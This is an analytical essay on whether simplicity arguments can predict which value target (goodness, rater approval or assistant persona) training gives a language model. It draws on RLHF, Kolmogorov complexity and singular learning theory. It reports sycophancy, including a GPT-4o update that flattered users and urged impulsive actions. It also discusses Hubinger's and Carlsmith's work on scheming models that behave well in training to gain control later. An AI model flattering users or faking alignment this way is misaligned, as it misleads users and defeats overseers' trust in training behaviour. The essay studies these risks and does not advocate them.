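# Is "Which Value Target Is Simplest?" a Well-Posed Question for Neural Networks?

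## What is being compared when someone asks which value target is simplest?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Developers start with random values and use an automatic procedure, stochastic gradient descent, to nudge them repeatedly in whatever direction improves the model's score on some task. The procedure ends at one setting of the parameters, but a great many others would have scored just as well, and some of those would behave quite differently on inputs that weren't in training.

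That gap matters most for a model's *value target*, which is what its behaviour aims at, as opposed to what it represents. A model can accurately represent what flatters people without aiming to flatter anyone. People predicting a future model's value target often argue that several targets fit the training equally well, so training will settle on the simplest. Three obvious candidates are real goodness, the approval of the people who rate the model's answers, and the character of a helpful assistant. Understanding why all three are plausible requires a rough idea of how developers make an assistant.

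### From predicting text to answering questions

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, explains why this simple task teaches so much. Continuing a worked multiplication requires the method of multiplication, and continuing a story in which David writes a colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job requires some model of what David wants. The resulting base model can continue text in the voice of many kinds of people and characters. By the time anyone rates its answers, it has already been trained on many examples of flattery, honest advice and helpful assistants.

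Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors to label data. They first trained the model to imitate written demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

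*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF in statistical terms as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy and possibly conflicting human preferences. This description does not specify what the hidden function represents. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

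Developers have since added to the recipe without replacing it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-standard sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, sometimes with another stage that rewards answers that can be verified as correct. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals that the company combines, including correctness, safety, adherence to its written guidelines and whether users like the answer.

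### Three targets and two prompts

*Goodness*, as a value target, means doing what is in fact good for the user and anyone else the answer affects. *Approval* means doing what raters would score highly. *Persona* means acting as the assistant character would. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant and compare it to a figure in a story that the model is writing.

The definitions can be distinguished only where the targets conflict. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) uses that principle to build a longer list of candidate goals. Under his definition, a model has a company's written rules as its goal if it follows them even where breaking them would earn a higher score. He also separates wanting to receive a reward from wanting to do the kind of thing that would have earned one. Approval, as defined above, is the second, so a model can aim at it long after people have stopped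 rating its outputs.

When a user asks for help with a spreadsheet formula that returns an error, the good thing to do is to supply a correct one. Raters who test it will score it above a broken one, and a competent, helpful assistant would supply it too. A model with any of the three targets therefore gives the same answer, and you can't tell from its high score which target it has. This overlap is largely by design, because developers hire raters to pick out good answers and shape the assistant character to give them.

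Now suppose a user has drafted a plan to remortgage the house and open a bakery. The user is thrilled with it and asks the model to say what is great about it, but the projections leave out the rent. Goodness calls for saying early and plainly that the plan loses money once the rent goes in. A rater who reads quickly, or who *is* that user, may well give the top score to warm praise. The assistant character might land somewhere in between: it opens with the plan's strengths because the user asked for them, mentions rent as a point to check, and offers to draft a letter to the bank. (How firmly it mentions the rent depends on which assistant character the model has learned.)

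*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often approval and goodness diverge in this way in real ratings. The study used an automated grader to measure how far answers in three collections of human preferences validated what the user had claimed. The preference for validation was weak overall. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, the preferred answer was the more validating of the pair 35.5% of the time and the less validating 24.9% of the time; the rest were ties. Much of the effect occurred where agreement was appropriate, as with accurate factual claims.

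When responding to invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the more validating answer had a 23.4 percentage point advantage in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. So the gap between approval and goodness depends a good deal on who does the rating.

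Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that a dataset with many valid claims may reward a model for agreeing because the claims are correct, yet still teach it a broader link between agreement and reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same hazard in the reward model, which can learn the heuristic that agreement is good.

The two targets differed visibly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, though some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Once released, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers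 and had probably amplified the model's shift towards them.

Flattery alone does not show that a model aims at approval, because a model that had only learned to play an obliging character would flatter people too. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe, in three openly documented models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, which came before preference training, each model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after both stages. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The models had three to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

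### The argument and its usual picture

When candidate value targets produce the same behaviour in training, which one a network learns depends on the training procedure's *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another, then shown the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape worked equally well in training, but according to Hubinger, the network always learns to sort by colour.

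A *simplicity argument* applies the same thought to values. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Several value targets would each lead a model to give the answers that training rewards.
2. The training data therefore cannot decide among them, and inductive bias must.
3. The inductive bias of training favours simpler solutions.
4. Target T is simpler than its rivals.
5. So training will probably produce a model whose behaviour aims at T.

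Pessimists and optimists can both use this form. A pessimist replaces T with approval or something stranger, and an optimist replaces it with goodness or the assistant persona.

Step 4 carries most of the weight, and the usual way to support it starts from a toy picture in Hubinger's talk. Imagine that a model consists of a world model (its knowledge of how things are), an optimisation procedure (its machinery for working out how to reach a goal) and the goal itself. Writing C for complexity, the total is then roughly

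$$C(\text{model}) = C(\text{world model}) + C(\text{optimiser}) + C(\text{goal}).$$

Any model that does well in demanding training has to understand the world and be able to plan, so Hubinger takes the first two terms to be essentially the same for every candidate. They cancel when two candidates are compared, leaving only the difference in complexity between their goals. If complexity is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the odds that training finds a solution, a model whose goal is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more likely. A seemingly minor difference between goals could therefore support a confident forecast of which one training will produce.

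Hubinger developed this picture to compare a slightly different set of candidates. He borrowed an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a company must choose a manager from among saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want the child to be pleased; and schemers, who behave well only to gain control. Saints correspond to goodness and sycophants to approval, while the assistant persona has no clear counterpart. Hubinger was worried about schemers because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so a schemer's goal can be arbitrarily simple.

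He also said that he did not necessarily expect real models to look like this. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) takes up the argument but gives it little independent weight. In the section *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith sets out Hubinger's sum, in which only the "goal slot" differs between models, and says it is not clear that this is right. Most simplicity arguments about values still need something like this sum, because without a separate goal term, "the simplicity of the target" does not obviously refer to anything.

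### What the argument takes for granted

The five steps depend on four assumptions: that there is a measure of simplicity, that the candidates are distinct objects, that one of them is the simplest, and that training favors candidates that are simpler by that measure. Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

A measure of simplicity is a rule that at least ranks the targets. Carlsmith distinguishes two serious options. One is the length of the model's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python. The other, which he calls *parameter simplicity*, is how many of its parameters the network uses for the algorithm. He warns against a third usage, "trivial simplicity", in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". If a thousand townspeople are equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer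 is a man with brown hair and a dog". Under this usage, step 3 is true by definition, and step 4 asserts what the argument was supposed to prove. The serious measures have other problems. For example, a ranking by program length might change with the programming language.

Even with an agreed measure of simplicity, step 4 requires goodness, approval and persona to be separate things that can be measured one at a time. If a model represents the assistant partly through its idea of a good person, these targets overlap, and the question of which is simplest may have no clear answer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides at least a hint of such overlap. It links the default assistant persona to a direction in a model's internal activity and suggests that this direction also encodes the character types on which the persona draws.

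The conclusion in step 5 names one target, which could be a problem even if we could measure simplicity perfectly and each target were self-contained. Kokotajlo allows for a model that weighs two goals against each other everywhere, and for one that pursues different goals in different situations. The second kind might give a bakery owner frank advice about money but flattery about the menu. There would still be a simplest single-goal target, but training would have produced something else.

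Last, training has to favour what is simple by the measure the arguer has in mind. Carlsmith suggests that it might, because an algorithm that uses fewer parameters frees the rest for other work that raises the score. But the outcome of training could also depend heavily on the path it happens to take. Hubinger accepts that this is possible and applies his simplicity analysis only to the case in which different paths lead to the same result. He cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, many times on identical data, and some of the resulting models generalised quite differently from others. An apparent bias towards simplicity can also have another cause. In a comment on the talk, a reader posting as TurnTrout argued that image networks rely on texture because developers train them on small random crops, which contain no whole shapes. Hubinger replied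 that data and inductive bias are both essential, and that neither alone determines what a network learns.

### What would make the question well-posed

In this report, the question "which value target is simplest?" is *well-posed* if it has an answer, the answer does not change with arbitrary choices, and the answer is relevant to what training produces. A choice is arbitrary if the person asking could make it either way without getting anything wrong.

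The question "Is the word for 'cat' shorter than the word for 'dog'?" shows how these conditions differ. The answer is yes in Spanish (*gato*, *perro*) and no in German (*Katze*, *Hund*), so the question fails the second condition unless it specifies a language. Even then, the answer wouldn't help someone predict which animal a family will adopt.

A question can be well-posed even if nobody knows the answer. Nobody knows exactly how many people were alive at noon yesterday, for example, but there is a definite number. A simplicity comparison could also be well-posed but very hard to settle, which would be a reason for more research. More careful measurement will not help if the question is ill-posed. There may be no answer if the candidates overlap too much, and the answer may change if the measure of simplicity depends on the choice of language. Even a stable answer would be useless for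 predicting what a network learns if training produces a mix of the candidates or follows something other than the chosen measure.

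## Does description length depend on an arbitrary choice of language?

The best-developed measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of bits it takes to specify something in a given language or code. A million zeros have a short description because a one-line program can print them, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the list itself.

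The standard way to make this precise is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object on a chosen universal computer. A universal computer can imitate any other computer if you first give it the right instructions. The chosen one is the *reference machine*, and a programming language can play the same part. For a reference machine U and a string of bits s,

$$K_U(s) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = s\},$$

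where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Carlsmith points out that Hubinger's measure, the length of a network's algorithm rewritten as code, is a close relative.

Kolmogorov complexity applies to strings. If each value target is written as a string, perhaps as the code of a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, then goodness and approval each have a definite complexity on machine U. The comparison between them may change on a different machine.

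### How far two languages can disagree

Let V be a second universal machine. Because U is universal, it has an interpreter for V: a string x that makes U run whatever follows as V would. Take the shortest program for s on V and put x in front of it. The result is a program for s on U, though perhaps not the shortest one, so

$$K_U(s) \le K_V(s) + |x|.$$

The same reasoning works in the other direction, with an interpreter for U that runs on V. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, then for every string s

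$$|K_U(s) - K_V(s)| \le c.$$

This is the *invariance theorem*. The constant c depends on the two machines and not on s, so it may hardly matter for a string of ten million bits. *Law without law* (2017), which applies these ideas to physics, describes how researchers in the field usually use an inequality of this kind to justify picking an arbitrary universal machine, and then define everything else relative to it.

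A simplicity argument, however, depends on the difference between two complexities. Write g for goodness, a for approval, and

$$\Delta_U = K_U(g) - K_U(a)$$

for the gap between them on machine U. The gaps on the two machines differ by

$$\Delta_U - \Delta_V = [K_U(g) - K_V(g)] - [K_U(a) - K_V(a)].$$

Each bracket lies between −c and c. If one is close to c and the other close to −c, the gap shifts by almost 2c. So the theorem guarantees the same ranking of the targets on U and V only if the gap on one of the machines is larger than 2c.

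Some invented numbers show how little this guarantees. Suppose the interpreters between Language A and Language B are each 300 bits long, and the shortest programs for the two targets have these lengths:

| | Approval | Goodness | Shorter target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 100 bits | 120 bits | Approval, by 20 bits |
| Language B | 180 bits | 90 bits | Goodness, by 90 bits |

Neither target's length changes by more than 80 bits between languages, well within the theorem's 300-bit limit, but the ranking still reverses. Under the theorem, goodness could even be 399 bits shorter than approval in Language B, at 1 bit versus 400.

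If each extra bit halves the odds that training finds a solution, a forecaster using Language A will favour approval by about a million to one, and one using Language B will favour goodness by about 10²⁷ to one.

### A machine built to order

Reversals like this are easy to produce on purpose. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with a "nice" universal computer and a string of a million coin tosses. If you feed the nice computer random bits, its chance of printing that exact string is about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a "bad" computer with two rules. If its program is the single bit 0, it prints the string. If its program starts with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the nice computer would. The bad computer is also universal, because it can do anything the nice one can with a program one bit longer. But if you feed it random bits, its chance of printing the string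 is more than one half.

The same trick works for value targets. Add a rule to Language A under which 0 outputs goodness and 1 passes the rest of the program to the old language. Goodness now takes 1 bit and approval takes 101. If you write the rule for approval instead, approval takes 1 bit and goodness takes 121. Merchants who paid for telegrams by the word did something similar with codebooks, in which a single word could stand for a whole sentence about the price of cotton. (The philosophical ancestor of the point is Nelson Goodman's "grue", an invented word for things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise, which makes some very odd hypotheses short to state.)

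Limiting the length of interpreters would exclude the rigged machine in Müller's example, since the nice computer can imitate the bad one only with an interpreter that contains all million tosses. But a limit may not work for value targets with short programs. An interpreter for the rigged version of Language A needs the 120-bit program for goodness and a little code for the extra rule, which could well fit within 300 bits.

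### The unchecked constant

Carlsmith raises the objection against simplicity arguments about scheming. He notes that people who discuss algorithmic complexity often ignore the choice of machine because it only adds a constant, but he finds it unclear when such constants matter, including in comparisons between AI goals. He also thinks the differences in simplicity between candidate goals may be quite small, which makes the problem worse because a smaller constant could then reverse the ranking. To answer him directly, a defender of step 4 would have to name the languages under consideration, put a limit on the length of the interpreters between them, and show that the gap between the targets is more than twice that limit.

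Carlsmith suspects that some discussions skip this check because they tacitly assume what he calls *simplicity realism*, the view that simplicity is objective and doesn't depend on the choice of programming language. On this view, the various measures all track simplicity imperfectly, as thermometers of different quality track temperature. A realist can therefore dismiss the rigged version of Language A as a poor measure of simplicity.

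The alternative to realism about simplicity is that only particular measures exist, such as length in Python, length in some other language, or the number of parameters a network uses. If so, the claim "goodness is simpler than approval" is incomplete until the speaker names a measure. Carlsmith declines to assume realism, and says that without it people need to be even more explicit about which measure they mean. He grants that different measures often seem to lead to similar conclusions, though he thinks this could have many explanations.

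### Does enough data make the choice irrelevant?

The usual defence of an arbitrary reference machine comes from the theory of prediction. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that considers every possible program. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, discards programs that the data contradict, and takes a weighted vote of the rest. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) sets out the classic guarantee that, if a deterministic program generates a sequence of bits, the number of mistakes the predictor makes is at most some multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Switching to another reference machine changes that complexity by no more than c, so it can raise the limit on mistakes by only a bounded amount, however long the sequence runs.

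The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg examines the argument, suggested in many writings on the subject, that a preference for simplicity is a reliable guide to the truth because Solomonoff's predictor has this preference and is provably reliable. But the proof of reliability holds for every universal machine, including one rigged in Müller's way, so it gives no reason to prefer one machine's ranking of simplicity to another's.

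The guarantee also offers little comfort when the question is about value targets. Goodness and approval do not grow longer as training goes on, so the constant never becomes small by comparison with them. More data won't settle the matter either, because the simplicity argument begins by assuming that the targets fit the training data equally well. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, after training data D the odds of approval against goodness are

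$$\frac{P(a \mid D)}{P(g \mid D)} = 2^{K(g)-K(a)} \times \frac{P(D \mid a)}{P(D \mid g)}.$$

If both targets lead to the same answers in training, the last fraction equals 1, and the odds set by the choice of language don't change. After a million questions about spreadsheet formulas, the forecaster using Language A will still favour approval by a million to one, and the forecaster using Language B will still favour goodness by the same odds.

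By contrast, goodness and approval can call for different answers to prompts like the one about the bakery. If each such prompt shifted the odds by a factor of two in the same direction, a few hundred would outweigh the largest gap that the example allows. But then the data would be selecting the target, so the constant becomes negligible only when the simplicity argument is barely needed.

Leike and Hutter show how badly an ideal agent can do when its evidence fails to separate its hypotheses. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, combines Solomonoff-style prediction with planning and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any policy that a computer could follow, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" reference machine that keeps AIXI stuck to it. This machine assigns most of the starting weight to a world that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but never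 gives any reward again once AIXI deviates.

As long as AIXI obeys, this world predicts the same things AIXI would ordinarily expect, so the world's weight never falls. AIXI will not disobey to test whether the threat is real unless it expects almost no reward from obeying. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it can therefore get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

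*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that no invariance theorem can exist for AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and notes that exploration can alleviate it. AIXI is a mathematical ideal, not a neural network, but its problem has the same cause as that of the two forecasters. Evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well can't correct a bad initial preference between them. Exploration helps because it produces cases where the hypotheses differ.

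No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because there is no general way to tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually stop and print the string. This alone would only make the comparison hard to carry out. But it also weakens the appeal to long data, since people have to use computable substitutes for Solomonoff's predictor, and these need not converge on the same predictions.

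An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why. For any computable predictor, we can generate a sequence by repeatedly finding the bit it rates as more likely and writing down the other one. A program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never does better than chance on it. A different computable predictor might learn the sequence easily, in which case their predictions could differ forever.

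### Do sensible languages agree?

A more modest reply is that nobody measures simplicity with rigged machines, and that ordinary programming languages mostly give the same simplicity rankings. This is surely right when the difference in length is enormous. For example, every language in common use has a shorter program for printing a million zeros than for printing a typical list of a million coin tosses.

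Simplicity arguments about value targets can rest on differences in description length as small as ten bits. Even if the interpreters between two languages were each only a thousand characters of plain text, or 8,000 bits, the invariance theorem would guarantee that the languages agree on which target is simpler only when the difference exceeds 16,000 bits. Ordinary languages might still agree about smaller differences, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

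A realist would say that the languages agree because they all track real simplicity. They may instead agree because people designed them for similar jobs and copied features from one another. If so, their agreement about how simple it is to sort a list is little evidence about the simplicity of goodness and approval, which the designers never had in mind.

It isn't hard to imagine sensible languages that would disagree. Suppose a marketing agency writes its software in a language with a built-in simulator of how people react to a piece of text. Approval is then a short program that runs the simulator on the raters and returns their score, while goodness requires a lot of new code about health, money and everything else that matters to people. A public health department might use a language with a detailed model of wellbeing built in, and there goodness could well be the shorter program. Neither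 organisation has rigged anything. (A trained model's own concepts might act as a built-in library of this kind, but the cost of aiming at one of them is a question about that model and not about languages in general.)

### Is some machine the natural one?

Most people would say that Müller's nice computer is a better reference machine than his bad one. Müller tried to justify that judgement mathematically, using the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. The nice computer needs a million bits to imitate the bad one, which needs only one bit to imitate the nice one.

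He therefore considered a random walk among all universal computers. At each step, you feed the current computer a random bit and move to whichever computer it now imitates. If only one of the two bits leads to another universal computer, you use that one. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its steps at each computer, that share would measure how natural the computer was. An average over all computers, weighted by those shares, would then give a measure of complexity that didn't depend on any one computer.

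Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. He constructed an endless chain of universal computers, each of which can lead either back to an ordinary machine or on to the next link. The chance of going back is 1/2 at the first link, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. A walk that enters the chain at the first link has at least this probability of never leaving:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \cdots \approx 0.289$$

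Over time, the walk drifts away for good instead of settling down.

Some restricted families of computers do have stable shares. In one of Müller's examples, every computer switches to the same universal machine when a certain code word appears in its input. Within such a family, the shares remove some of the dependence on any single machine, but somebody still has to choose the family. Müller also showed that no such family is uniquely natural, because relabeling the outputs of all its computers, using any rule that a program could apply and reverse, gives another family with stable shares.

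Müller thinks this shows more broadly that every attempt to eliminate the constant must fail, because you have to encode anything other than a string as one before you can measure its complexity, and the result may depend on the encoding. For example, you could encode the state of a box of gas by listing the positions of the particles and then their velocities, or the other way round, and the same state may have a different complexity under each scheme. He proved the results about random walks, but his argument for this broader conclusion is informal, and someone might have an independent reason to prefer one encoding.

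The ambiguity does affect value targets, because you could write goodness as a function that scores answers, a function that scores their consequences, or a procedure that produces answers. Choosing a reference machine does not determine which of these to measure.

Leike and Hutter consider a simpler requirement, that an acceptable machine and a standard reference machine should have short interpreters for each other. They note that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that the requirement might not exclude much. To imitate a dogmatic machine, an ordinary one needs little more than a description of itself, the policy and the level of expected reward at which AIXI gives up on the policy, so the interpreter is short if the policy is simple. If that level is one thousandth of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary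 one with an interpreter of at most 10 bits.

You could instead pick the universal machine with the fewest parts, but counting parts requires a list of standard parts, and that list would be another language. In 2015, Leike and Hutter wrote that the question of which machine to use had no answer in sight.

Once someone fixes a reference machine and an encoding, the question of which target has the shortest description has a definite answer, even if nobody can compute it. Without those choices, the question fails the second condition for being well-posed, because two people can choose differently, without either making a mistake, and get opposite rankings. Someone could still defend a particular comparison by showing that the difference in length is too large for any reasonable change of language or encoding to reverse. They could also look for a reason other than taste to use one measure.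 Neural networks might provide such a reason, since training adjusts a particular set of parameters and doesn't require choosing a programming language.

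## Does the network itself supply a measure of simplicity?

A defender of simplicity arguments can reply that nobody has to pick a programming language to measure simplicity, because each network supplies its own measure. Its architecture (the layout of its units and their connections), the random distribution its starting parameters are drawn from, and the optimiser that adjusts them are facts about the system. Together with the data, they determine how easily training can produce a given behaviour. A researcher's preference for Python, for example, doesn't affect how many parameters a network needs to sort a list.

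Parameter simplicity, which counts the parameters that a network uses for an algorithm, fits this reply well. Carlsmith often prefers it to the length of the algorithm rewritten as code, because it avoids an arbitrary step and refers to a resource that training has to work with. He leaves open how to measure it, which is difficult because a network may spread one job over millions of parameters.

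One way to make the idea precise is to count how many settings of the parameters produce each behaviour. Imagine a tiny network with 100 parameters, each of which is either on or off. If one behaviour requires particular values for 20 of them and the other 80 can take any value, 2⁸⁰ settings produce it. A behaviour that requires particular values for 30 has only 2⁷⁰ settings. If you set every parameter by tossing a coin, the first behaviour is about a thousand times as likely as the second. Fixing ten fewer parameters has the same effect here as saving ten bits did in Hubinger's toy sum, but without the need to choose a programming language.

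### What random parameters compute

The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with that setting, meaning its output for every possible input. Many settings can lead to the same function. The network's *prior* probability for a function f, written P(f), is the chance of getting f if you draw the parameters at random from the distribution that developers use to start training.

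Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, estimated these probabilities for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew parameters at random 100 million times. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, whereas if every function were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The researchers estimated that the probabilities range over about 38 orders of magnitude.

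To say which functions were simple, they needed a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute. They wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, from the family of methods behind zip files. Roughly, it goes through the string from left to right and counts the new patterns. The function "copy the first input" might be 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which contains very few patterns, while a list of coin tosses contains many. The probabilities followed a bound of the form

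$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where K̃(f) is the Lempel-Ziv estimate, and a and b are constants that don't depend on the function. If a is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling on a function's probability. Because it is only a ceiling, the bound also allows some simple functions to be rare.

Training differs from drawing parameters at random, so Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random, with equal probability, would do no better than chance on the other half. The trained networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. The researchers then combined the prior with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and this predicted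 the main trends in what a thousand trained networks had learned.

This is good evidence for something like step 3 of the simplicity argument, at least for small networks and simple tasks. But although each complex function is unlikely to be drawn, there are far more complex functions than simple ones, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. In the more strongly biased networks, the two effects nearly cancelled, so a random draw was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describes the bias as exactly counteracting the growth in the number of functions.

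Many functions can share the same value target, because two models that both aim at goodness can still differ in what they know and how they phrase an answer. The rule that each extra bit halves the odds applies to single functions, so comparing goodness with approval requires adding up the probabilities of all the functions that aim at each. The target with the longer description could be more probable if enough functions aim at it.

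A simplicity bias that helps networks learn facts may not apply to their goals. Carlsmith notes that if the bias works because patterns in the world tend to be simple, that explanation doesn't easily carry over to goals, since there are no "true goals" for a model to discover (setting aside some forms of moral realism). A network's goals might be biased toward simplicity anyway, but the network's success at recognising digits or predicting text is not much evidence of this.

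### When "simple" only means "likely"

The reply from physical facts risks circularity. If the network's own prior defines the language, "simple" may mean only "likely under the prior", which is Carlsmith's trivial simplicity. Someone could then say that training will probably produce approval because approval is simple for this network, and that it is simple for this network because training will probably produce it.

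The theory behind the bound on P(f) is open to this suspicion. Suppose you know a network's prior and want a code for naming functions. You can give short names to likely functions and long names to unlikely ones, so that the name of f takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. Anyone who has a description of the prior can decode the names, so

$$K(f) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)} + c,$$

where c covers the description of the prior and the decoder. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c), which is the bound again. The derivation uses no fact about neural networks except that a program can compute the prior. Even a machine that picked evenly among all 2¹²⁸ functions would satisfy it, because each function would have probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and no function needs much more than 128 bits.

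Carlsmith makes this criticism of a summary he had read, and says he hasn't investigated the result in any depth. He adds that one of its proponents claims the result is not trivial, though he doesn't yet see how. He rightly finds the experiments more substantive. Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined without reference to neural networks, so the experiments, which found that random networks favour strings with low complexity, could have found otherwise.

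Mingard and colleagues also showed that the bias toward simple functions can weaken, which would be impossible if "simple" just meant whatever a network favours. They used networks of tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, and increased the spread of the random starting weights from 1 to 8. The networks with the wider spread produced complex functions much more often, and after training they made significantly more mistakes on simple targets. The researchers found the same pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, where they measured complexity by how densely the boundaries between a network's answers were packed.

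An independent measure brings back a little of the arbitrariness that the network was supposed to remove. The string for "copy the first input" is simple only if you list the 128 inputs in a sensible order, and a scrambled order would make it look random. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results, so the broad trend probably doesn't depend on the choice of measure. But a trend across 38 orders of magnitude can persist under many changes of measure that would reverse the order of two functions with nearly equal complexity.

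### Measuring a trained network by its wiggle room

*Singular learning theory* is a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. It offers a more direct way to measure how much of a network a solution uses. Start with a trained network and its *loss*, the error score that training reduces. Let the loss rise by a small tolerance ε, and ask how large a region of nearby settings stays within that limit. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region behaves like

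$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, and m, the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction.

In a network with two parameters, λ is 1 if the loss forms a round bowl, so that both parameters matter. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter then shrinks the region a hundredfold. If the loss forms a trench, so that one parameter can change without affecting the loss, λ is 1/2 and the region shrinks tenfold. More complicated shapes can have a λ of 1/4, and the region then shrinks by a factor of about three. For an ordinary bowl with d parameters, λ is d/2, so you can think of 2λ as an effective number of parameters. In a neural network, this may be far smaller than the actual number.

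Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this coefficient to *minimum description length*, the principle that a good model of some data is one that lets you send the data in a short message. Their proof uses a two-part code. A sender and a receiver both know the network's architecture. The sender first transmits a choice of model, using a code that the two have agreed on, and then transmits n pieces of data in the code that this model makes efficient. The excess length, compared with the message that someone who already knew the true source of the data could send, is

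$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

A solution with a smaller λ therefore costs less to describe.

The sender and receiver use a code based on parameter space rather than a language like Python. A model gets a short code if it occupies a large volume of that space, and Urdshals and colleagues write that this makes it simpler "according to the model's own implicit bias". This is the most developed version of the idea that the network supplies its own language. It is also nearly circular in the way described above, since the code is short precisely because the volume is large. A comparison with something else keeps it from being trivial.

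Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of λ with how much a model can be compressed in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved at different points in training. They rounded every parameter to a limited set of values and found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ generally needed finer rounding, and the relationship was close to a straight line over the saved copies included in the fit, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). The models had up to 6.9 billion parameters, which makes this test much more realistic than one on functions of seven inputs. But the fit covers only selected stretches of training, and nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. The researchers warn that their estimates are sensitive to the settings of the estimation method and probably differ from the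 true values.

The coefficient describes a whole trained solution at a given loss, including everything the network has learned about grammar, chemistry and French. To use it to compare value targets, you would need two networks with the same loss that differ only in whether they aim at goodness or approval. You would also need very accurate estimates of λ, because a difference of 1 changes the relative volume by a factor of n, the number of data points, ignoring smaller terms. With a million data points, an error of 1 in either estimate would shift the comparison a millionfold.

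The main obstacle is that the loss depends only on what a network does on the data, and better estimates wouldn't change that. If none of the training prompts separates goodness from approval, a network that aims at goodness can have exactly the same loss as one that aims at approval. Both could even be in the same low-loss region, and then λ would describe that region without showing which of the two is simpler. You could tell them apart by adding prompts like the one about the bakery, but then you would be measuring how well each network fits the new dataset instead of the original one.

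### A different design has a different bias

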